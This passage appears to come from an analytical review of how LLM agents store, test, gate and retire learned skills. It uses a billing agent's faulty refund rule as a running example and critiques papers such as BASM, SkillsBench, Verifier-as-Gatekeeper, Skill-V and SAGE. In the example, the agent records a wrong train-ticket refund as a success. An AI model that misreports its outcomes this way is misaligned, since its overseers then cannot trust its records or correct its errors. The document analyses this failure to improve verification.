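BASM stores seven fields for each skill. The goal, procedure and tools describe how to do the task. Applicability conditions state when the procedure is safe, risk cues describe signs that it is unsafe, avoidance rules list actions to avoid in particular situations, and recovery notes suggest a correction after a failure. Before the agent acts, a checker compares the proposed tool call with the fields of every retrieved skill that concerns the same tool or goal. It runs exact text and format checks first, then uses a language model for ambiguous conditions. The call goes through only if all of those skills permit it,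 so one overly restrictive skill can block a correct action.

The fall in the margin from 10.71 to 2.26 overstates what the boundary fields contribute. When Lin and colleagues replaced these fields with the same amount of irrelevant text, the margin was 6.60, and with extra procedural text it was 5.14. The procedural text therefore produced about two thirds of the fall without containing any boundaries. Even with the boundary fields, the margin was positive, so the model still leaned towards the wrong tool on average, though much less strongly.

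Another test gives better evidence that the fields themselves matter. Lin and colleagues left the prompt unchanged but blocked the small model Qwen3-8B from attending to the boundary fields when it made its choice. The margin rose by 3.45, while blocking random text of the same length had no such effect. The 3.45 rise is about 41% of the gap between BASM and the plain procedures, although the paper gives the recovered share as 69.4%. With Qwen3-14B, the margin rose by only 0.27.

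The effect on completed tasks varied widely between models. On 168 tasks from AppWorld, the set of simulated everyday apps, the success rates were:

| Model | No memory | Procedure only | Procedure and applicability conditions | BASM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 46.4% | 53.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 66.1% | 60.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 35.1% | 53.0% | 53.0% | 54.8% |

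BASM scored highest in every row, but the largest improvement that Lin and colleagues report, 23.8 points, is over no memory on Qwen3-14B. The gain over plain procedures was 10.7 points on that model and 1.8 points, or three tasks, on the largest model. On BFCL, a benchmark of 800 function-calling tasks, BASM similarly beat plain procedures by about five points on the two smaller models but by less than half a point on the two larger ones.

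Applicability conditions alone, which come closest to the classical precondition, did not reliably help. They led to a gain of seven points on Qwen3-14B and a loss of six on Qwen3-32B. For the smallest model, the AppWorld gain also depended on a repair loop that gives the agent a hint after a failed action. Without the loop, BASM's prompts led to 29.2% success, slightly below the rate with no memory. Some of the benefit therefore came from recovering after mistakes, which a billing agent cannot always do.

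### The refund rule with a precondition

Written in BASM's format, the refund strategy might contain these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Return money that a customer paid twice for one purchase |
| Procedure | Find the pair of charges, ask the payment provider, refund the second charge |
| Tools | Account lookup, provider query, refund |
| Applicability condition | The provider or merchant confirms that there was only one purchase |
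| Risk cue | The merchant sells tickets, or anything else that people often buy in pairs |
| Avoidance rule | Do not refund while the number of purchases is unknown |
| Recovery note | If the second charge was for a separate purchase, try to reinstate it and tell the customer |

For the café lunch, the provider confirms a single purchase and the agent issues the refund. For the train tickets, the railway's record contains two orders, so the condition fails and the agent returns to the customer's request for receipts. The check takes one query in each case.

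In a third, harder case, the agent can't tell whether the condition holds because the provider's system is down or the merchant is a market stall that keeps no order records. A checker that returns only yes or no must treat "unknown" as one or the other. In the earlier example of 100 matching pairs, 90 were accidental duplicates and 10 were deliberate purchases. Suppose the provider answers for 80% of each group and is always right. The agent then correctly refunds 72 duplicates and leaves 8 deliberate purchases alone, but 18 duplicates and 2 deliberate purchases remain unresolved. If unknown counts as yes, the agent makes 90 correct refunds and 2 wrong ones. Counting it as no avoids the wrong refunds but leaves 18 customers waiting for money they are owed. The agent could instead treat unknown as a reason to gather evidence, for instance by asking the customer how many tickets she bought,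 which takes one message and could settle most of the 20 cases.

None of this helps if the condition was never written down, as in the original refund rule. BASM takes its risk cues, avoidance rules and recovery notes from failed attempts at similar tasks, and after the café case there are no failed attempts to draw on. It also rejects any skill with empty risk cues or avoidance rules, so a model that has seen only the café lunch must fill them in. It might write "do not refund if the amounts differ", which has the right format but does not help the traveller. The first train refund would be the ideal failure to learn from, but the agent recorded it as a success. A person who knows that families buy several tickets could add the condition without waiting for a failure.

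Even if a condition is recorded, the agent may not see it. To save space, BASM includes a skill's boundary fields in the prompt only if they overlap enough with the current situation. A warning about families who travel together has little in common with a message asking for receipts, so the software might leave it out. A safer design would always show the agent the conditions for any action that is hard to reverse.

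### When a mismatched strategy does no harm

A strategy that does not fit the task need not lead to an error, because the model may notice the facts and depart from the procedure. Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, tested this with a procedure for finding the cheapest way to buy several products: search for each product, take the cheapest valid item, and add up the prices. Cao then wrote tasks that the procedure did not fit in four ways:

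- The customer wanted four packs of almonds and three of rice crackers, and the procedure had no step for quantities. Adding one price for each product would give $5, but the right answer was $17.
- The task supplied a complete table of products, and the procedure called for a search of the shop's site.
- A discount applied to one particular pair of items. The two cheapest items cost $8 together, but the discounted pair cost $7.
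- A similar discount applied, but the model had to work out which pair qualified from labels in the table.

Each kind of mismatch had two tasks, and Cao ran each task with the original procedure, a paraphrase, a version adapted to tables and no procedure. Cao ran each combination once, for a total of 32 runs, all with the small model qwen3:8b. The model made none of the errors that Cao had defined in advance. It multiplied by the quantities, did not ask for a search and applied every discount.

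The 32 runs provide limited evidence because at most 18 of them could have shown an error caused by a mismatched procedure. Eight runs had no procedure, and two of the eight tasks were controls without a conflict. Even if the 18 runs were independent random trials, a true error rate of 15% would produce no errors about one time in twenty. Cao's 27 earlier runs included three errors, all with a stored procedure. In one task, the model chose the more expensive almonds with two versions of the procedure and reported $36.80, but without a procedure it found the correct total of $20.00. Follow-up tests found no recurring cause.

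Lin and colleagues found a strong leaning towards the wrong tool in the same small model that Cao used, and both studies switched off its extended reasoning. The results are compatible because the experiments differ. Lin and colleagues measured the model's leaning just before it chose among similar tools, whereas Cao looked at final answers. Cao's tasks also stated every fact needed for the right answer in a short prompt, so the model could correct a bad procedure by reading the task. The billing agent can't do this, because the customer's message doesn't give the number of tickets. Cao suggests that the next experiment should make the facts harder to reach.

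Larger and more realistic tests show weaker benefits from stored skills, along with some signs of harm. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, collected 34,198 skills from public code repositories and tested three models on 84 tasks from SkillsBench, three times each. The pass rates were:

| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
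|---|---|---|---|
| Skills that people wrote for the task | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Five retrieved from a collection that includes those skills | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Five retrieved from a collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

When no skill in the collection was made for the task, Kimi and Qwen did worse than with no skills at all. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models, but the differences are small, about five of 252 runs for Kimi and two for Qwen. Claude loaded a skill in only 16% of its runs in that setting, so it avoided most of the possible harm.

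The same habit made Claude reject useful skills. When given the skills people had written for the task, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs. Telling it to load them all raised its pass rate from 51.2% to 55.4%. Agents judge whether a skill applies mostly from its name and short description, so they wrongly reject some skills as well as wrongly accept others.

An agent can fit stored skills to the task before relying on them. Liu and colleagues had the agent attempt the task once, judge which retrieved skills had helped, and write new instructions from the useful parts. When the collection included suitable skills, this raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% but lowered Kimi's from 33.5% to 26.7%, perhaps because Kimi misjudged which skills were useful. When the collection lacked suitable skills, the method made almost no difference to Claude's pass rate. It also needs a trial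 run for every task, which is reasonable for writing code in a sandbox but not for issuing refunds.

### How long an approval lasts

A strategy can pass every check and become wrong later without a word of it changing. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, lists tasks, tools, models, software environments and safety constraints among the things that drift after someone has written a skill. The skill still runs, but the assumptions behind its approval no longer hold. For the refund rule, changes like these should each trigger a new check:

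| Change | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The payment provider starts to reverse duplicate charges by itself | Whether the agent would now refund the customer twice |
| Interface | The provider renames the field that contains its confirmation | Whether the precondition check still finds the fact |
| Model | The company replaces the agent's language model | Whether the new model follows the rule's wording in the same way |
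| Policy rule | The company now requires the merchant's consent to a refund | Whether the procedure includes that step |
| Mix of tasks | A railway joins the card scheme, and ticket pairs become common | How many matching charges are deliberate purchases |
| The strategy itself | A model merges the rule with a similar one | Whether the conditions survived the edit |

Strategies at different levels of detail go out of date at different rates. Cao adapted a shopping program to six versions of a web shop and had to change the code that read titles and prices, found the search button and submitted queries. The written procedure reportedly stayed the same. This is weak evidence, since Cao reconstructed the history afterwards and the program never used the written procedure. But it suggests tying each check to what the strategy depends on, so that an interface change triggers a new check of the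 code and a change in discounts triggers a new check of the procedure.

Software can detect some of these changes before a task fails. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, built SkillGuard, which reads a skill's text, extracts its assumptions about outside services, software packages and settings, and tests them. It separates values the skill depends on from values that merely appear in it. A version number may be a requirement in one skill and only an example in another, so a monitor that reacts to every new version raises many needless alarms. In Fan and colleagues' tests, probes without this distinction produced 40% false positives. SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases without a harmful change, and with the strongest model it found 76% of known harmful changes. A company can schedule a routine check for the changes SkillGuard misses and for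 changes outside the software, such as a new refund policy.

Edits are easy to overlook as a trigger for rechecking because they are meant to improve the strategy. *SKILL-KD* (2026) traces how a series of local fixes damaged a skill library. In one case, a spreadsheet skill contained a correct method for calculating tiered bonuses, but a later edit that fixed a real failure elsewhere weakened the calculation. Rerunning the skill on cases it used to handle would expose such damage, which a test on the newly fixed case would miss.

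### Probation and retirement

A company cannot foresee every change, so it also needs to judge strategies by their recent results. The system in *From Memory to Skills* puts new skills on probation, archives unreliable ones, and can narrow a skill's recorded scope when a user corrects it. After one traveller's complaint, for example, it could stop applying the refund rule to ticket purchases but keep applying it to cafés.

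The agent should reset a strategy's reliability score after a significant change. The refund rule in the earlier example had 97 successes in 100 uses and a score of 98/102, or 0.96. If the payment provider then starts reversing duplicates itself and the next 20 uses all fail, the score is 98/122, or 0.80, which might still clear the threshold. If the agent had returned the rule to probation and restarted the count when the provider changed its system, three failures would have lowered the score to 1/5, or 0.20.

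The study's researchers also tested filtering by applicability directly. When they inserted retrieved skills without that filter, success fell by between 1.5 and 3.9 percentage points in all five areas they tested. These drops are consistent with a loss of one to three tasks in each area, or about eight in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues argue that unlimited growth harms a library of skills that an agent writes for itself, because retrieval gets worse and unsuitable skills reach the prompt more often. They propose retiring skills according to their results, limiting the number of active skills, and giving the model general guidance on how to write a skill. They tested these measures together for 100 rounds on a hard subset of MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. The share of held-out problems that the agent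 solved at the first attempt rose from 0.258 to an average of 0.584 over the later rounds.

Two ablations, in which the researchers disabled or distorted part of the system, help explain the gain. When the agent kept its library but never received skills from it, performance changed by only +0.002, so the gain depended on using the skills and not just on repeated rounds. When the system retired skills too early, performance changed by −0.019, leaving the agent slightly worse than at the start. Retiring skills on too little evidence can evidently cause false rejections that hurt performance.

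The whole remedy produced the rise to 0.584, and retirement may account for only part of it. Guidance on how to write skills could improve a library even if no skills were retired. The setting also suits retiring skills by their results, because unit tests determine whether each program works. By contrast, a billing system that judges rules by completed payments could retire a better rule because that rule sometimes holds a payment back.

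Song and colleagues define a skill's utility as the share of recent tasks that used it successfully, and their system retires skills with low utility. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, this and other maintenance raised the success rate of agents that retrieve skills by 0.68 to 2.90 percentage points. In their larger test libraries, the researchers had planted many of the defects, such as duplicates and missing validators, which the maintenance rules are designed to find. Scoring skills by how often they are used also risks retiring strategies that are rarely needed. A procedure for helping a customer whose card has been stolen abroad may go unused for months and score low only because such thefts are rare.

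## Testing a strategy before it is admitted

Voyager, the Minecraft agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, tested skills before storing them. After writing a program to craft a pickaxe, for example, it ran the program in the game and kept it only if the task succeeded. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Self-Evolution Backfires* that Voyager never checked whether a new skill made the agent worse at other tasks. The refund rule would have passed Voyager's test, because it completes the café task it came from.

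The omission matters more for written guidance than for programs, because guidance in the prompt can influence tasks it was never meant for, while a crafting program does nothing until the agent calls it. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a critical review of skill evaluations, cites evidence that a skill's name and description can change an agent's behaviour even when the agent never opens the skill. An admission check therefore has to test for harm on other tasks as well as success on the original one.

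### What each kind of test can detect

| Test | How it works | A fault it could find in the refund strategy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | A program confirms that every required field is present | There is no field for preconditions | A precondition that is present but useless |
| Unit test | A program runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs | The code refunds both charges | A mistake about when to refund, if the test's author shares it |
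| With-and-without replay | The agent attempts the same tasks with and without the strategy | The agent refunds tickets that customers wanted | Harm on kinds of task outside the test set, and small harms that chance hides |
| Scoring of recorded attempts | A program applies the strategy's stated conditions to old trajectories | An earlier refund went wrong because nobody had confirmed the error | Changes in what the agent would do with the new text |
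| LLM review | A language model reads the strategy, sometimes with the evidence behind it | The rule contradicts a policy rule | A plausible error that the reviewer also believes |

Only replaying tasks with and without a strategy shows what an agent does with the strategy in its prompt, and the result depends on the tasks chosen. Shen, Li and Zhang (2026) argue in *SkillOpt-Lite* that these tasks must differ from the ones that shaped the strategy, since otherwise a strategy that fits only the quirks of those tasks will score well. They criticise several systems for testing an edit on the same failures that prompted it. With m separate validation tasks, the gap between a strategy's measured and true success rates is unlikely to exceed a bound proportional to √(ln(1/δ)/m), where δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it, so halving the bound takes four times as many tasks.

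Shen and colleagues also had a coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, edit a skill document using the records of one batch of tasks, without validating the edits. They compared the results with SkillOpt, a system published by Yifan Yang and colleagues in 2026 that repeatedly edits a skill document and validates each edit. On mathematics and document-reading benchmarks, the unvalidated edits beat the results SkillOpt reached after four full passes through its training tasks. On a spreadsheet benchmark, the edited skill did worse than the skill it replaced. Only a test on further tasks could distinguish the harmful edit from the good ones.

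### Three critics and a joint selection

Shang and colleagues built a fuller admission check, Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, for an agent that works through a computer's command line. The agent runs on the model Hy3 and attempts tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, where a fixed program judges each result. The researchers divided the benchmark's 89 tasks into 50 for learning, 14 for gating and 25 for a final test. Each of five rounds follows these steps:

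1. The agent attempts the 50 learning tasks, and a language model distils the trajectories into written skills. New skills start in a "cold" store that the agent cannot see.
2. A format critic, which is an ordinary program, checks that each skill has the required fields.
3. A behaviour critic compares the agent's success on the 14 gating tasks with and without the new skill. The skill passes if success does not fall.
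4. A semantic critic makes one language-model call to look for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe advice.
5. Skills that pass all three critics become "warm", but the agent still cannot see them.
6. A joint selection starts with an empty set and adds whichever warm skill most improves success on the gating tasks. It continues until no remaining skill improves the result. The chosen skills become "hot" and enter the agent's prompt.

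The behaviour critic accepts ties because a skill that seems neutral alone may help in combination with others. The joint selection addresses the opposite problem, where skills that are harmless alone conflict with each other. Suppose that under one billing skill the agent waits for the payment provider's answer before refunding, and under another it closes any request that has been idle for a minute. Either skill could pass alone, but together they could close every refund request before the provider replies.

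Selecting skills one at a time can miss skills that only help together. For example, one skill might find a railway order number and another might use that number to check for separate tickets. If neither improves success without the other, the method would add neither. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is a heuristic and is not guaranteed to find the best set.

They also state that the format check and the behavioural replay require no language-model calls. This is true of the format check, but the agent that attempts the tasks during replay is itself a language model, so for replay the claim can only mean that no extra model judges the result. Testing one skill on 14 tasks takes at least 14 agent runs, plus runs without the skill for comparison. Replay therefore probably takes more computation than the semantic critic, which makes a single call.

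### What happened with and without the gate

Shang and colleagues compared an agent that used the gate with one that stored every distilled skill. Both started with the same three general, human-written skills. With only those skills, the agent solved 46% of the learning tasks.

| Round | Success without a gate | Skills in use | Success with the gate | Skills in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
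| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

Without a gate, the agent's success rate rose and then fell most of the way back. With the gate, it rose in every round, although in round 2 it was slightly lower than without the gate. Shang and colleagues attribute the lower rate in round 2 to false rejections, which do more harm while the agent has few skills. After five rounds, the difference was largest on the 17 hardest tasks, where the agent solved 59% with the gate and 35% without it.

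The 72% figure is for the 50 tasks the agent learned from, so it is optimistic, as Shang and colleagues say. On the 25 test tasks, the gated skills raised the same model's success from 32% to 44%, or three more tasks. That comparison did not include an ungated agent, so it shows that the skills helped but not that the gate did. The researchers also gave the frozen skills to four other models, and each solved two to four more test tasks than with the starting skills.

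The only comparison of gated and ungated skills on unfamiliar tasks used another benchmark, InterCode NL2Bash, where the model translates each of 200 instructions into one command. Success was 57.5% with the starting skills, 65.5% with all 179 ungated skills and 69.0% with the 37 gated ones. The gap between gated and ungated skills is only seven tasks, which could easily be chance. Even storing every skill improved on the starting set here. Shang and colleagues suggest that bad skills do less damage on short tasks because the agent uses few skills at a time.

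On the learning tasks, the 95% confidence intervals are about 30 points wide, and the two agents' intervals overlap in the middle rounds. The ungated agent's curve rises and then falls, while the other agent's only rises, and Shang and colleagues argue that chance could not produce this difference. However, they report only one five-round sequence for each agent, and a single unlucky batch of skills in round 4 could have caused the ungated agent's decline. Repeating the sequence several times would show whether the decline is typical.

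Deleting harmful skills after they had been admitted recovered little of the lost performance. When Shang and colleagues removed eight harmful skills from the ungated agent's final collection, success rose from 50% to 52%. Their more precise figures show a recovery of 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost since round 3, or 14%. When they also removed every skill the agent had distilled while it could see the harmful ones, it recovered 6.7 points. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in the version-control program Git had led to two more skills, for merging and rebasing. These two remained after the researchers deleted the first, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks.

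This agrees with the earlier evidence that some of a rule's effects remain after it is deleted, but the 17% is fragile, since two points on 50 tasks is one task. Shang and colleagues also overstate the remaining loss by calling it irrecoverable. A company that kept a copy of the round-3 collection could reinstall it and get back the 62% agent. It would lose any good skills the agent had learned since, and the agent would still be ten points below the gated one.

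To see which parts of the gate mattered, Shang and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured success on the learning tasks after round 5.

| Gate | Success | Skills in use | Loss, in tasks out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72% | 37 | – |
| Without the format critic | 70% | 37 | 1 |
| Without the semantic critic | 68% | 40 | 2 |
| Without joint selection | 64% | 58 | 4 |
| Without the behaviour critic | 62% | 45 | 5 |

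The two parts that run the agent made the largest difference. Format errors did little harm, apparently because the model ignored or repaired malformed skills. Shang and colleagues conclude that the three critics catch largely separate kinds of harmful skill, but these totals are not enough to establish that. A list of the skills each critic rejected would show how much the critics overlap. The smallest loss, one task in 50, is well within the noise and may not be real.

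### Tests that a language model writes

Terminal-Bench 2 came with tasks and checking programs that people had written. Most companies have no such benchmark for their own work, so several systems have a language model write some or all of the tests.

*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attaches to each skill a set of criteria that a program can check against a trajectory, such as required steps and forbidden actions. A language model proposes the criteria, which are then checked against recorded outcomes. The criteria may be too loose if an attempt meets them but fails the task, and too strict if an attempt breaks them but succeeds. The model can then propose a revision, which has to pass an evidence gate.

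The gate applies the old and new criteria to the same recorded attempts and treats each verdict as a prediction of success or failure. It accepts the revision only if three measures get no worse:

- the share of all attempts where the verdict and the outcome disagree;
- the share of successful attempts that the criteria reject;
- balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected.

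If the revision changes a criterion that every attempt must meet, at least one measure must also improve. In the simulated household ALFWorld, for example, one skill's criteria accepted an attempt that had collected one object when the task required two, so a revision added a count. Another skill treated two identical actions in a row as a sign that the agent was stuck. A revision raised the limit to three because a successful attempt had included a repeated action. The revised criteria still rejected two thirds of the successful attempts on record, but the gate accepted the revision because it was better than the previous version.

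With the gate, the system committed 10 revisions and the agent succeeded on 95.3% of tasks. Without it, the system committed 46 revisions and the agent succeeded on 75.0%. The gate may account for only part of the difference, because Ma and colleagues also trained the model's weights during each run, so the two agents' weights differed as well as their stored skills. Only 9 of the 46 revisions made without the gate worsened any of the three measures. In a narrower comparison, the researchers kept the trained model fixed and changed only its library. Success rose from 89.0% with the initial skills to 95.3% with the final ones, but this 6.3-point gain reflects all the additions and revisions to the library, including new skills.

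Skill-V's gate checks revisions but not new skills, which become available to the agent as soon as they are distilled, before they have any criteria. Because the gate uses old trajectories and does not run the agent again, it cannot show how a revised procedure would change the agent's behaviour.

The evidence gate depends on correct outcome labels. Suppose a model proposes a sensible new criterion that the provider must confirm an error before any refund. The café refund meets this criterion, but the train refund does not. If the agent wrongly recorded the train refund as a success, along with the café refund, the criterion appears to reject a good attempt. All three measures then get worse, and the gate rejects a revision that would have prevented further mistakes.

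*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses one session of a language model to write a skill and another session of the same model to write tests for it. The testing session receives the task, its input files and the skill's output, but not the skill's code or the reasoning behind it. When a test fails, the testing session sends back a diagnosis and the first session revises the skill. When the skill passes all these tests, the system runs it against hidden tests written by people, which return only a pass or a fail. If it fails, the testing session writes harder tests. The process allows up to 15 repairs and five attempts at the hidden tests.

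On 85 tasks from SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 30.6% with no skills, 53.5% with human-written skills and 71.1% with skills from this process. Without the generated tests, but with up to five rounds of pass-or-fail feedback, it passed 41.1%. That is close to the 42.4% it passed by reading the background documents and attempting each task directly, though both figures come from single runs. It seems that the diagnoses helped the model repair its skills and that pass-or-fail feedback alone did not.

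The system develops each skill for one task, so the 71.1% does not measure how well skills carry over to new tasks. The hidden tests that end the search also appear to be the ones that produce the final score, and the human-written skills were not improved against those tests. A single pass seems to have been an unreliable guide to later performance, and some skills may have passed by luck. During development, 75 of the 85 skills (88%) passed the hidden tests at least once, but the average pass rate over five later evaluations was 17 points lower.

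One task shows how a skill's writer and its tester can miss the same problem. The agent had to find a planet's orbital period to five decimal places from measurements of a star's brightness. The skill used a standard algorithm that treats each dip in brightness as a box. The testing session used the same algorithm for its own estimate and accepted any answer within 1%. The skill passed all 15 generated tests but only three of the four hidden ones, because its answer was not precise enough.

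After another failure, the first session switched to an algorithm with a more realistic model of the dip and got 3.24156 days. The testing session, still using the box method, got 3.24158 and marked the better answer as wrong. Both sessions' use of the box method had earlier contributed to a false acceptance, and the tester's continued use of it then caused a false rejection. Separating the sessions kept the tester from copying the skill's reasoning but did not stop the same model from choosing the same method. For the same reason, a session that has learned from the café case would probably test the refund rule on more restaurants.

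Different models may share fewer mistakes. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes EDV, a system in which two models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four attempts and writes lessons, which enter memory only if both of the first two models approve them. These two models read the evidence but do not rerun the task. They should catch a lesson such as "change the order of the steps and retry" after an airline's system has refused a travel certificate that its rules do not allow. The certificate caused the refusal, so storing that lesson would preserve the mistake.

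Zhu and colleagues tested the reviewers on lessons from a simulated shop's customer service. People had judged 80% of the lessons correct.

| Rule for keeping a lesson | Wrong lessons rejected | Correct lessons kept | Kept lessons that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| First reviewer approves | 60% | 90% | 90.0% |
| Second reviewer approves | 68% | 88% | 91.7% |
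| Both approve | 88% | 82% | 96.5% |

The table also shows that the two reviewers' mistakes were close to independent. The first approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the second 32%, so if their mistakes were independent, both would approve about 13% (0.40 × 0.32). Both actually approved 12%. The figure would have been 32% if the second reviewer had approved only wrong lessons that the first also approved. The paper does not give the number of lessons, and a second reviewer using the same model as the first might have done worse. When Zhu and colleagues used one model for every role, the agent later succeeded on between 86.6% and 87.1% of the shop's tasks, compared with 88.6% when they mixed models. That difference may not come from the review alone, because the mixed models also produced different trajectories and lessons.

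The systems thus differ in who supplies the test and in what settles whether a strategy has passed.

| System | Source of the test | What settles the result |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier-as-Gatekeeper | Benchmark tasks, plus one model review | The benchmark's checking programs and the review |
| Skill-V | Criteria from a language model | Outcomes of recorded attempts |
| CoEvoSkills | Tests from the model that wrote the skill | Hidden tests that people wrote |
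| EDV | Two models' reading of the evidence | Their agreement |

Only EDV relies entirely on agreement among its models, so a mistake they share can pass. Tool feedback in the trajectories may expose the mistake, but Zhu and colleagues note that a tool can accept an action that breaks the rules.

### Telling an improvement from luck

Even a sound test can miss flaws when it covers few tasks. Suppose a skill has a flaw that affects 5% of tasks. The chance that a random set of 14 tasks contains no affected tasks is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. A gate with 14 tasks, like the one in Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, would therefore miss the flaw about half the time, even if it judged every task correctly. A set needs 59 tasks to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected task.

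Including an affected task does not guarantee that the gate will reject the skill, because an agent's results vary from run to run and a gain on one task can cancel a loss on another. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 14 tasks and attempts each three times with a new skill and three times without. If the skill has no effect, the agent's success rate will still fall by chance in about 46% of such tests, and the behaviour critic will reject the skill. If the skill lowers the true success rate on every task from 50% to 40%, it will still pass about one time in five. An agent is often nearly certain to solve or fail a real task, which reduces the noise, but a comparison on 14 tasks remains rough.

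Choosing the best of many edits makes the noise more misleading. If an optimiser proposes 20 edits that change nothing, their scores will still differ by chance, and the highest score will tend to be a lucky one. If the scores vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve, the best of the 20 will look on average about 1.9 standard errors better than it is. On 100 tasks with a success rate near 50%, a standard error is 5 percentage points, so an edit that changes nothing could appear to gain more than 9 points. On 14 tasks, it could appear to gain 25. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect for decisions in general in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. The effect is smaller when all the edits are tested on the same tasks, because some of the luck then raises or lowers every score together and does not affect which edit is chosen.

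SkillOpt accepts an edit whenever the average score on its validation tasks rises. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, identify two faults in this rule. It can mistake luck for improvement, and the average can hide damage to tasks that the agent already solved. Their replacement gate compares the old and edited skills task by task. It counts the wins, w, where only the edited skill succeeds, and the losses, ℓ, where only the old one does. It ignores tasks where both succeed or both fail. The gate accepts the edit if it meets three conditions:

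- the weighted gain w − λℓ is above zero, where λ is at least 1 and makes a loss count for more than a win;
- the share of previously solved tasks that the edit breaks is no higher than a limit τ;
- a statistical test finds that so many wins would be unlikely, with a probability below α, if the edit brought no real gain.

The statistical test treats each task on which the two skills differ as a coin toss, with heads counting as a win for the edit. With λ = 1, the coin is fair, because a worthless edit should win half of these tasks. For an edit with w wins and ℓ losses, the gate calculates the chance of at least w heads in w + ℓ tosses. For a larger λ, the probability of heads rises to λ/(1 + λ), so an edit needs a higher share of wins to pass.

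Suppose an edit to the refund strategy removes the query to the payment provider. On a set of validation cases, the agent now completes eight refunds that it used to abandon when the provider's system was down, but it also refunds three pairs of tickets that customers wanted. The net gain of five cases raises the average, so SkillOpt's rule accepts the edit. The new gate rejects it at α = 0.05, because the chance of at least eight heads in 11 tosses of a fair coin is 0.11, which is above 0.05. If a wrong refund counts as much as three abandoned ones (λ = 3), the weighted gain is 8 − 3 × 3 = −1, and the edit fails before the statistical test.

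This caution causes false rejections. With λ = 1 and α = 0.05, an edit with no losses needs five wins to pass, since the chance of five heads in a row is 1/32, or 0.03. With λ = 2 it needs eight. On a set of 14 tasks, five wins would mean a gain of 36 percentage points, so the gate would reject nearly every modest improvement. Accepting edits by statistical test therefore requires a larger validation set than Verifier-as-Gatekeeper used. Wang and colleagues note that the test can overlook small but consistent gains, because it counts wins and losses but ignores their size.

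They compared the two gates on five benchmarks with four models, using the same optimiser, the same number of proposed edits and the same token budget. The results with DeepSeek-V4 were:

| Benchmark | Solved tasks that accepted edits broke: SkillOpt | The same: SAGE | Final score: SkillOpt | Final score: task-by-task comparison only | Final score: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 36.5% | 0.0% | 34.15 | 46.58 | 48.78 |
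| SpreadsheetBench | 16.6% | 0.0% | 47.56 | 50.97 | 51.22 |
| SearchQA | 4.8% | 3.7% | 81.71 | 82.44 | 84.15 |
| OfficeQA | 42.8% | 0.0% | 32.93 | 40.48 | 45.12 |
| ALFWorld | 2.5% | 1.9% | 66.58 | 69.92 | 72.92 |

SAGE had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and beat SkillOpt by an average of 8.73 points. The task-by-task comparison, which detects what an edit broke, accounted for 6.20 points of that margin, and the statistical test accounted for the other 2.53.

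Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain when the results are this consistent, but it may explain individual differences. On the first four benchmarks, every SkillOpt and SAGE score in the table corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 82, which suggests test sets of about that size. If so, the SearchQA gain is two tasks. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs and don't say how many edits each gate accepted. They tuned λ, α and τ on held-out data without reporting the values, whereas SkillOpt's rule has no such settings to tune.

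They also argue that SAGE helps most on benchmarks where SkillOpt's edits break the largest share of solved tasks. The results for LiveMath and OfficeQA fit this claim, but those for the other benchmarks don't. SkillOpt's edits broke 16.6% of solved tasks on SpreadsheetBench and only 2.5% on ALFWorld, yet SAGE gained 3.7 points on SpreadsheetBench and 6.3 on ALFWorld.

The share of broken tasks is hard to interpret. Zhang's review warns that differences between paired runs include chance variation, so they do not measure the share of tasks on which a skill has become worse. Suppose an agent solves every task 70% of the time and an edit changes nothing. Of the tasks it solves before the edit, about 30% will fail on the next run and count as broken. The coin-toss test still works because chance produces roughly equal numbers of wins and losses, each about 21% of all tasks. But the 42.8% for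 OfficeQA may include many tasks that the edit never harmed, and a gate with a strict limit τ could therefore reject a good edit.

SAGE's statistical guarantee covers one comparison at a time. If 20 worthless edits each have a 5% chance of passing and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A stricter threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025, would keep this chance below 5%, but an edit with no losses would then need nine wins. The alternative is to choose the best edit on one set of tasks and confirm it once on a fresh set. Luck on the first set does not carry over to the second, but the confirmation can only detect failures on the kinds of task the second set contains.

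## When the tests resemble past cases

Suppose the billing company tests its refund rule on 60 past cases from a file of double-charging complaints, all true duplicates, and the rule passes every one. By the earlier calculation, 59 tasks will probably include at least one affected by a flaw that occurs in 5% of cases, but only if they are a random sample of the rule's future work. This file isn't a random sample, because customers who wanted two tickets don't complain about two charges, and even another 6,000 cases from it would not include them.

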